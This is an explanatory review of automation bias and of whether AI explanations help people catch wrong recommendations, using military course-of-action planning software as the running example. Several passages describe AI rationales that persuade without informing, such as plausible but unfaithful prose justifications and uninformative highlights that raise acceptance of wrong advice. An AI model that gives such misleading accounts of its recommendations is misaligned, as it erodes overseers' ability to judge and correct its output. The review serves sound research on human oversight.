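# Explanations that raise reliance on AI advice, right or wrong, and what they mean for military decision aids

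## What automation bias is and why armed forces ask AI to explain itself

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it oneself, and so to accept its errors. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. It now matters to military planning staffs too, because software has begun to do part of their work. An officer might have a few minutes to accept or reject an air mission plan that software drew up and ranked above two others. The software attached a fluent paragraph explaining that the northern route avoids the known air defences, a tanker is within reach and there is fuel to spare. This explanation matters most when the plan is wrong. If the plan depends on a tanker that will not be there, does the explanation help the officer notice?

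Software of this kind is a decision aid, which recommends an action or judgement that a person may accept or reject. The plan is what the military calls a course of action, meaning one possible way of carrying out a mission. A staff compares it with others before the commander chooses.

The US Air Force has tested how well software writes such plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an experiment named DASH-2, algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, and a general told reporters that people would have to keep checking them. Nellis Air Force Base published better figures for the follow-up, DASH-3. The best software took under a minute and 97% of its courses of action were viable, compared with around 19 minutes and 48% for people. *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks commentary on automation in headquarters,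 notes that a single vendor had cleaned and prepared the data before the software received the problem, and that the trial lasted two weeks. The US Army took its own planner, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a US military news release on DVIDS.

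If a 97% success rate held up in the field, nearly every plan the reviewing officer saw would be sound. The rare bad plan would be hard to spot because it would have the same format and be written just as confidently.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias leads an officer to accept wrong recommendations, which is called overreliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because a machine gave it, leads to the opposite error of rejecting right recommendations, called underreliance.

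Human-factors researchers had a similar pair of terms well before the current wave of AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglect of it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, and blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without asking how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand checks and the alarm goes off wrongly in one check out of a hundred. Operators then hear about ten false alarms for every real one. Someone who stops listening to that alarm has no particular prejudice against machines and has simply learnt from experience, so not every rejected recommendation is a case of algorithm aversion. (They also had a word for managers and designers who automate a job without regard to the people left running it: "abuse".)

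Trust is a cause of both errors. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and distinguished it from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. The review's example of too much trust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. As an example of too little, it cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

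The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the aid is to be right. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates more capable automation from less capable. Resolution matters to an officer who correctly believes that an aid gets nineteen plans in twenty right. The officer has the right amount of trust in the aid overall but still doesn't know which plan is wrong. An explanation would have to help with that, and a general rise in trust would not. This is also why experimenters measure how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, rather than only asking how much they trust the aid.

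### What happened in the cockpit simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could err, and told them that the gauges and the map never did.

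The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six more. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. An error of commission is following a wrong directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%, even though infallible instruments on the same screen contradicted them.

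According to the published abstract, the unaided participants outperformed those with the imperfect aid. That is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Subtracting the averages in Skitka's report shows that aided participants gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided ones on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on roughly one event in five before participants did better without it. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is fair for button presses but a poor assumption for attack plans.

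The students followed bad directives even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. Its directives were right 94% of the time, and the students put the figure at about 82%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. So people can be fairly sceptical of an aid and still not check it, at least when they are busy with something else.

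Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive. Telling students that they *must* verify did not reliably help. Teaching them about the bias reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, so they still followed many wrong directives, and it did not reduce errors of omission.

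Studies have found automation bias in professional pilots as well as in students using a desktop simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

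In a related study of airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from an after-the-fact analysis and may only show that careful people feel accountable. When pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but would have supported their decisions.

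None of these aids gave reasons, so it remains open whether reasons would have helped. Because an explanation comes with a recommendation, it is more relevant to errors of commission than to errors of omission. If the planning software never considers a fourth course of action, it has no reasons to give about it, and the officer's best chance of noticing the omission is that the reasons for the other three reveal what the software took into account.

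### The hope behind explainable AI

In May 2017, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, launched a four-year programme called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Machine learning had produced accurate systems, especially neural networks, whose workings were hard for anyone to understand. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's public page, calls explanations essential if "future warfighters are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such machines. The word "appropriately" matters because the stated goal was never to make soldiers trust AI more in every case.

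*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the agency's intended user as an end user who depends on a system's recommendations. One example is an intelligence analyst who receives leads from software that often raises false alarms, and who must decide which to report. The analyst would like answers to questions such as "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The theory is that an explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning their working idea of how the system behaves. The user should then be able to predict where the system will succeed or fail, and rely on it only where they expect it to succeed.

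Each step could fail, and the programme's designers knew it. Gunning and Aha insisted that no automatic score could show that an explanation works, and that people had to use the systems in experiments, with and without explanations. The planned measures covered user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust. It was wise to measure these separately, because a user may rate an explanation as clear and useful and then decide no better than before.

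By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies. Turek, the programme's manager at the time, lists the teams' conclusions in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations are more helpful when the AI is incorrect. That would help the officer with the missing tanker, and it runs against the worry that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. But Turek gives this finding in one line, without rates of accepted errors, and some 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, many of them presumably online. The finding is a reason to look closely at experiments with planted errors (mistakes deliberately put into recommendations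 to see whether people catch them), but the evidence is too thin to settle the matter.

### What an explanation can look like

The term "explanation" covers anything shown with a recommendation to give the reasons for it, and different kinds of explanation let a person check different things.

Highlighted features show which inputs most influenced the output. In Gunning and Aha's illustration, a system labels a picture as a cat and points to the fur, whiskers and claws. A rule states a condition and its consequence, such as "if the aircraft would land with less than its reserve fuel, reject the route". An officer can check such a rule against doctrine or the fuel figures.

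Some AI systems justify a judgement by showing similar cases they have learnt from. Turek's slides include a tool that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images and shows each new image beside others with and without the condition. Radiologists who tried it could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. Learning how the software behaves was a partial success, but predicting an aid's answer is different from knowing whether that answer is right.

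A reasoning trace lists the steps that lead to a conclusion, such as "the bridge is down, so the road is closed, so the convoy must use the ford." Early AI systems worked by explicit logical inference and could print such a trace directly. Gunning and Aha note that users still found these traces insufficient.

A rationale is a prose explanation that argues for the recommendation, like the officer's paragraph about the northern route. It is the easiest form to read and perhaps the hardest to assess. One approach that Gunning and Aha describe trains a second neural network to write explanations for the first, much as software writes captions for images, without explicitly identifying the features the first network used. The text may then be plausible but have little to do with how the recommendation came about. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the recommendation. It may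 still not be useful, since a true account of a long calculation can bury the one bad assumption in it, while an unfaithful paragraph could happen to mention the tanker and prompt a phone call. A War on the Rocks commentary argues, by contrast, that as models improve, persuasive reasoning may hide a weak assumption from a military officer who did not build the plan, but it reports no test of this.

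### Three readers of the same explanation

The use of an explanation depends on who reads it. Turek's slides distinguish three groups of readers. Developers use explanations to debug and test a system, service members use them to make decisions, and policymakers and regulators need to know whether decisions were defensible. The slides also include after-action reviews in the timeline of a system's life, and an investigator who conducts one needs much the same information as a regulator.

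An engineer testing a system has weeks to work, thousands of cases and usually the right answers for them. If highlighted features show that a classifier attends to the background of a photograph instead of the aircraft in it, the engineer can retrain it, even if the flaw was invisible in any single case. An investigator works on one case but knows how it ended, and can check each stated reason against what happened. Faithfulness matters most to the investigator, because an invented reason would misdirect the inquiry.

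The officer has one plan, a few minutes and no outcome to compare it with. An explainability requirement (a rule, principle or contract term that an AI system must be able to explain its outputs) might be well worth having for the engineer or the investigator without helping the officer catch a bad plan. It could even make the officer worse at catching one, if the explanations make every plan more convincing. Automation bias is a problem most of all for the officer, who has to act before anyone knows whether the aid was right.

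## How to measure whether an explanation informs or only persuades

A reviewing officer can accept or reject a plan, and the plan can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) shows them in a branching diagram, but they also fit into a table.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
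|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Each row gives one rate. The right-acceptance rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that people accept. The wrong-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. The letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm" in signal detection theory, which models how people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. (The second name is awkward here, because a "false alarm" is a bad plan that someone accepts without any alarm at all.)

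Someone who accepts every plan has H = 1 and F = 1. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has 0.5 for both. Neither person is telling good plans from bad ones, and H alone would not show that.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, also depends on how good the aid is. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, then

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

The first term counts right recommendations that people accept, and the second counts wrong ones that they reject. The formula is correct only if rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision. That is true for a yes-or-no question, but an officer who rejects a bad route may then pick a worse one.

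### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every recommendation leaves the reader with some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, so a plot of them would show two overlapping bell curves, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. The reader accepts any recommendation that seems sound enough to pass some cut-off.

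Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, it is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reader cannot tell right from wrong at all. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both come from H and F:

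d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That share of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 98% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 78%.

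*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses these two quantities to describe how people take advice from AI. A negative c means a person tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means the person tends to reject it.

In these terms, an explanation that only persuades lowers the threshold, so H and F both rise while d′ stays the same. An explanation that informs raises d′. Many explanations probably do both, so an experimenter needs to measure both the threshold and d′.

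The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, a change of threshold can look like a small change in discrimination. The formulas also fail when someone accepts every right recommendation, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add half an acceptance to the count and one case to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. A person who accepts four wrong recommendations out of four then has an F of 4.5/5, or 0.90, and with so few cases the correction affects the result nearly as much as the data do.

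### A worked example

In this invented example, officers without explanations accept 80% of right plans and 50% of wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these rates to 90% and 70%. An informative explanation also raises acceptance of right plans to 90%, but cuts acceptance of wrong ones to 33%.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
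| F | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.90 | −0.42 |
| Accuracy when 80% of plans are right | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| Wrong plans accepted, out of all plans, when 80% are right | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Accuracy when 60% of plans are right | 68% | 66% | 81% |

The persuasive explanation more than doubles the officers' lean towards acceptance and slightly worsens their discrimination. If the aid is right 80% of the time, accuracy still rises from 74% to 78%, so researchers who reported only accuracy would count the explanation as a success. But out of every 100 plans they see, the officers now accept 14 bad ones, up from 10. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 68% to 66%.

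The break-even point follows from the accuracy formula. Write ΔH and ΔF for the rises in the two rates. The explanation adds pΔH correct acceptances and (1 − p)ΔF wrong ones, and these are equal when

p = ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF).

Here, the explanation improves accuracy if the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time (0.2/0.3) and reduces it if the aid is right less often.

Accuracy treats accepting a wrong plan and rejecting a right one as equally bad. An explanation does net harm when accepting a wrong plan is more than pΔH / [(1 − p)ΔF] times as harmful as rejecting a right one, where p is the share of the aid's plans that are right, and ΔH and ΔF are the increases in acceptance of right and wrong plans. If ΔF is twice ΔH, that threshold is two at p = 0.8. It is about 16 for an aid that is right 97% of the time, the share of viable plans that the Air Force reported for its best software. The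 actual ratio of harms could exceed even 16, because staff who reject a sound plan might lose a few minutes turning to the next one, while accepting a bad plan might lose an aircraft and its crew.

A lower threshold can still be an improvement. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models how people and machines jointly classify targets, derives the best threshold from the frequency of real targets and the relative harm of the two errors. The same reasoning applies to plans. If 80% are right and both errors are equally harmful, an officer should accept even some plans that look rather poor. At that rate, the best threshold is the midpoint, c = 0, only when accepting a wrong plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Persuasion could therefore help officers who reject too many plans out of algorithm aversion, although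 telling them the aid's track record might help as much without explaining any particular plan.

### Other measures and how they mislead

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They found little consensus on how to measure it. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, and only eight underreliance.

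Accuracy is most misleading when the aid is better than the person. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that any gain from an explanation may then reflect blind trust in the aid. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a hypothetical aid that is right 70% of the time. Two explanations both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them right. With the second, they accept 90%, including every wrong one. In the terms used here, F is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

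**Plain agreement** is the share of decisions that match the aid's advice. Some experimenters also report a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the aid's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the aid was right. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that people who accept 70% of the recommendations from an aid that is right 70% of the time can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate. In the invented example, agreement at p = 0.8 rises from 74% to 86% with the persuasive explanation and only to 79% with the informative one, so anyone choosing by agreement would wrongly pick the persuasive one.

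**Weight on advice** suits numerical estimates. Suppose an officer expects a convoy to take six hours, the aid says ten, and the officer settles on nine. The officer has moved three of the four hours towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. This shift makes the estimate more accurate if the journey takes ten hours, but less accurate if it takes six. Averaging the weight over many estimates hides this difference unless the experimenter separates good advice from bad.

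**Self-reported trust**, measured by questionnaire, helps show whether people would want the aid, but *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) cautions that higher reported trust does not necessarily come with better reliance. To learn whether people trusted the right plans more than the wrong ones, an experimenter would have to ask about each plan separately.

**The share of accepted answers that are wrong** is easy to confuse with F, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Its denominator is everything people accepted, right or wrong, so it depends heavily on p. If people accept 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and half the recommendations are wrong, then about 38% of those they accept are wrong. If only 3% of recommendations are wrong, the figure drops to about 2%, although these people are no better at spotting errors. A commander needs this number to know how many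 approved plans will be bad, but differences between experiments mostly reflect how many errors the experimenters planted.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

H and F cannot show whether a person followed the aid or had already reached the same conclusion. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures reliance along two dimensions, both of which require people to answer before they see the advice.

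Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which the person switched to the aid's answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which people kept their own answer. For two-option questions, RAIR is H calculated only for cases where the person and the aid initially disagreed, and 1 − RSR is F with the same restriction. About half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used these measures.

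Counting only the cases where people first disagreed with the AI can change the sign of c. Berger and colleagues pooled ten sets of human decisions and found that, in those cases, people adopted the AI's right answers 34% of the time and its wrong ones 20% of the time. These rates give a c of about +0.6, which makes people look stubborn. However, people already agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of all cases. Counting those as acceptances raises H to roughly 0.82 and F to roughly 0.55, which gives a c of about −0.5. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reader comparing experiments has to check which cases went into the rates.

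RAIR and RSR also leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the aid's advice contain the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from a decision when the two agree. The missing tanker could easily be such a case. If the officer also assumed that the tanker was available, an explanation might have been the best chance of noticing the mistake, but neither measure would show whether it helped.

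Inconsistent terminology makes reliance harder to measure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares approaches that label the same behavior differently. Switching from a wrong answer to the aid's right one is "appropriate reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

Asking people for their own answer first may also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first guess, and that in many real decisions they don't form an independent judgement before seeing the AI's advice. An officer reviewing a plan that software produced in seconds will probably not have drafted one already.

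### The rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging reliance by whether each recommendation was right. If an aid is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case and the officer is right six times in ten, following the aid is sensible every time, including the time it is wrong. The usual scoring counts following it that time as overreliance. It also gives a wrong choice in a near toss-up the same weight as a glaring mistake.

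Their alternative compares people with an imaginary decision-maker who reasons perfectly from the available information. This decision-maker sees each case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, then chooses which answer to follow. The benchmark is the score from these case-by-case choices, and the baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better overall. The difference between the two scores is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

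An invented example shows how the method divides the shortfall. An officer and an aid disagree about ten plans. The aid is right about six and the officer about four, so always following the aid scores six. Suppose a perfect reader could settle every dispute from the information given. The benchmark is then ten, four more than the score from always following the aid. The officer follows the aid seven times and is right to do so five times. The officer is also right in two of the three remaining cases, and so scores seven.

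A perfect reader who had to follow the aid seven times would score nine, because one of those seven would have to be a mistake. The lost point is the reliance loss, which measures points lost by following the aid too often or too seldom. The other two points the officer missed are the discrimination loss, which measures points lost by following it on the wrong occasions. Reliance loss is 25% of the gap and discrimination loss is 50%. Here the officer would gain more by choosing better which plans to accept than by accepting fewer.

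Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' online experiment, which used law-school admission questions. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but most of their shortfall was discrimination loss. The main difficulty is calculating the benchmark. When every case is different, researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right on similar cases, and treating each known outcome as predictable overstates how well the imaginary reader could do. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases.

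In their framework, a perfect reader gains nothing from an explanation, because it only restates information from the case and the recommendation, which the reader already has. Any benefit to real people must come from making that information easier to use. This assumes that the person can see everything the software used. A planning officer often can't, so an explanation that mentions which tanker the plan depends on may supply a fact that was nowhere else on the screen.

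### What makes a course of action wrong

All of these measures require someone to decide which recommendations were wrong. There is little to dispute when a gauge is in its red zone, but a course of action is harder to judge because nobody knows the outcome when the commander chooses, or ever learns what the rejected plans would have achieved. The result of the chosen plan is a poor guide, since a sound plan can fail because of weather and a reckless one can succeed.

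Commercial lending has the same problem. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) tested software that recommends whether to make a loan. They note that the true outcome is visible only for the option someone selects. They scored the software against a synthetic ground truth, meaning estimates of what each option would have produced, so its 85% accuracy measures agreement with those estimates. A military simulator could grade plans in the same way, but the grades would depend on the simulator's assumptions about the enemy.

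Experimenters can avoid much of this by building recommendations that are wrong by design. For example, they can write a plan that relies on a tanker listed as grounded in a maintenance report in the officer's folder. Everyone can agree that this is a mistake, and the officer has a fair chance to find it. The error must be serious enough to make the plan unsound. If a spare tanker is nearby, the plan may still work, and an officer who accepts it has not necessarily been careless. The experimenter must also record whether the error is in the plan or only in the explanation, because Raees and Papangelis point out that a right recommendation can come with a wrong explanation.

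A plan can also break a constraint, for example by landing an aircraft with less than its reserve fuel or crossing airspace that the orders forbid. Software can check many such rules, so this kind of error is easy to score. However, a plan can pass these checks and still be poor. If "viable" in the Air Force trials meant roughly that a plan passed such checks, the 97% figure doesn't show how many of the viable plans were good.

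The remaining approach tests judgement more directly by having the aid recommend a plan that is worse than another on every criterion the commander has set. If the plan is slower, riskier and uses more fuel, no reasonable set of priorities would favour it, and nobody has to decide how much risk an hour is worth. But real staffs mostly choose between a faster plan and a safer one, so these test cases are easier than the decisions they usually face.

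A low F on one kind of error is weak evidence of a low F on others. An explanation that lists the aircraft a plan depends on could help an officer find the grounded tanker. It would not help much with spotting a plan that is worse than the alternatives on every criterion, because the officer can see that only by comparing them.

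## Experiments with highlighted features, rules and examples

By 2020 several experiments seemed to show that people decide better when AI advice comes with an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed these experiments and found that in each one, people with an explained AI did better than people working alone, but the AI alone would have done better than both. On a nutrition task, for example, unaided people were right 46% of the time, the AI 75%, and the two together 74%. People could have made gains like these just by trusting the AI blindly.

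### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered correctly about equally often. If the two make different mistakes, a person who knows when to trust the AI can do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. These questions gave explanations a fair chance to produce it.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

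| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Right answers from the AI | 42 | 42 | 13 |
| AI accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Accuracy of unaided people in an earlier trial | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong and explained its answer, compared with showing only its confidence | Lower | About 5% higher | Lower |

One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw both and an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. In another version, it also highlighted words for the opposite answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sets of highlights only when the AI was less confident than usual. One of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand for some groups, in case the software's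 highlights were poor.

No software of the time could explain the LSAT answers sensibly, so a researcher condensed the explanations in a preparation book to at most two sentences each, then wrote arguments in the same tone for the wrong options. These explanations were not faithful, because they had nothing to do with how the AI had chosen its answers. They also gave readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, since every option came with a neat argument.

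On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Each group had about 100 people with fairly similar scores, so a gain of two or three points would probably have shown up. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either, and phrases picked by hand did no better than those chosen by software.

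This flat average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues plot these differences but print few of the numbers. Because the AI gave 42 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, acceptance of the wrong answers could rise by five points for every one-point rise in acceptance of the right ones without lowering overall accuracy.

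Book reviews were the exception, probably because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on them unaided. Participants learnt after every question whether they had been right. One wrote that after two wrong answers they gave up on the AI's advice and read every review carefully. An officer who approves a plan doesn't find out within seconds whether it was right, so planning staffs mostly can't learn to distrust an aid this way.

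Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence score. The AI correctly judged 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident, and 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted all of the AI's confident answers and judged the rest with the 82% accuracy of people working alone would score about 89%, the same as the group that saw confidence scores. (This assumes that people find both halves equally hard, which may not be true.) The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but they did not improve accuracy. People still had to work out the right answer for themselves, and nothing warned them about the AI's one confident mistake.

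Few participants said they used the explanations to check the AI's advice. In the comments that the researchers classified, 138 people (42%) mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 (5%) said they had examined the AI's reasoning, and 29 said they had used the highlights to skim the review. On beer reviews, participants who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases were more likely to rate the AI's help useful than those who saw only confidence scores (70% against 57%), although the two groups were about equally accurate.

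In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 75% of the cases and people in 65%. Participants answered first and could then switch to the AI's answer. Those who saw the AI's confidence scores switched more often when it was over 80% confident, and seemed to trust it less when it was under 60% confident. Without the scores, participants relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. In a second experiment, giving reasons for each prediction instead of scores did not make people's trust better calibrated.

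Even the calibrated participants made no better final decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Knowing when to doubt an aid helps only someone who has a better answer. A planning officer sometimes has one, such as when a maintenance report that the software never received lists the tanker as grounded.

### Highlights that carried no information

If explanations work by informing people, those that contain no information should have no effect. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested this with hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written to deceive. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the AI's answer, and to 72.5% when they also saw the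 ten words that most influenced that answer highlighted in shades of blue. The AI was right 87% of the time.

Here too, the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice appear only in a graph, but they can be calculated from the totals. People with highlights agreed with the AI 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. Because the AI was right 87% of the time, they must have accepted about 79% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, so they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

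People who saw the AI's answer without highlights scored 61.9% and accepted right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, they can have accepted at most about 66% of the wrong answers, so highlights raised that rate by at least eight percentage points. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also concluded from Lai and Tan's graph that the explanations had made people accept the AI's answers whether or not they were right.

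Lai and Tan then highlighted the same number of words at random. People agreed with the AI 73.4% of the time. Agreement can have been no more than about 66% without highlights, so random highlights produced over half of the increase seen with real ones. Lai and Tan take the remaining gap as a sign that people found useful information in the real highlights, but it could equally mean that real highlights look more convincing. Useful information should have led people to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, but those who saw real highlights showed no significant difference.

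Telling people that the AI was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, made them follow its advice more than telling them nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant the AI was correct 5 times out of 10.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues used words instead of highlights in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. In a laboratory study, 30 people used an app that recommended meals and gave either no explanation, a real one or one that conveyed no information. The empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as the real ones. The study had only ten people per group and measured trust with a questionnaire, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with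 random highlights, which found a change in what people did.

### Rules, similar cases and predicted outcomes

Rules and examples should be easier to check than highlighted words, which make no claim that a user could dispute. Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI* (2021), using software that advised on insulin doses for people managing diabetes. A rule told the user which condition had led to the advice instead of an alternative, while an example showed a similar past situation. Rules gave people a slightly better understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance over advice without explanations.

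This is a problem for the theory behind DARPA's programme, in which a better mental model leads to better reliance. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that their explanations described a single decision without its causes. People can see what the software did from a rule such as "below this glucose level, recommend a lower dose", but they still need some medical knowledge to judge whether the level is sensible.

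Later results are mostly similar. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compared highlighted features, examples and both together among 274 people. None of these improved any form of reliance over advice alone. People who saw examples, with or without highlighted features, relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. The paper also cites a contrary result from Humer and colleagues, whose participants identified wrong advice about images better with examples than without. Noticing that last year's convoy route is a poor guide to this year's takes more knowledge than seeing that two pictures don't match.

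For planning software, the most relevant explanation may be a forecast of each option's outcome. Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right about eight of them. People who saw the expected profit or loss from lending and from refusing followed the AI more often than those who saw no explanation and those who saw how much weight the model gave to each fact about the borrower. The increase was especially large when the AI was wrong. The researchers call this a pilot study and its findings preliminary.

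The result makes sense because a single model produced both the forecasts and the recommendation. If it overestimated a borrower, its profit forecast was also too high and seemed to confirm the bad advice. A planning tool that displays expected losses and arrival times beside each course of action could mislead in the same way. An officer would learn more from a forecast by a separate model, or from the assumptions behind the numbers.

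### When more detail hides an error

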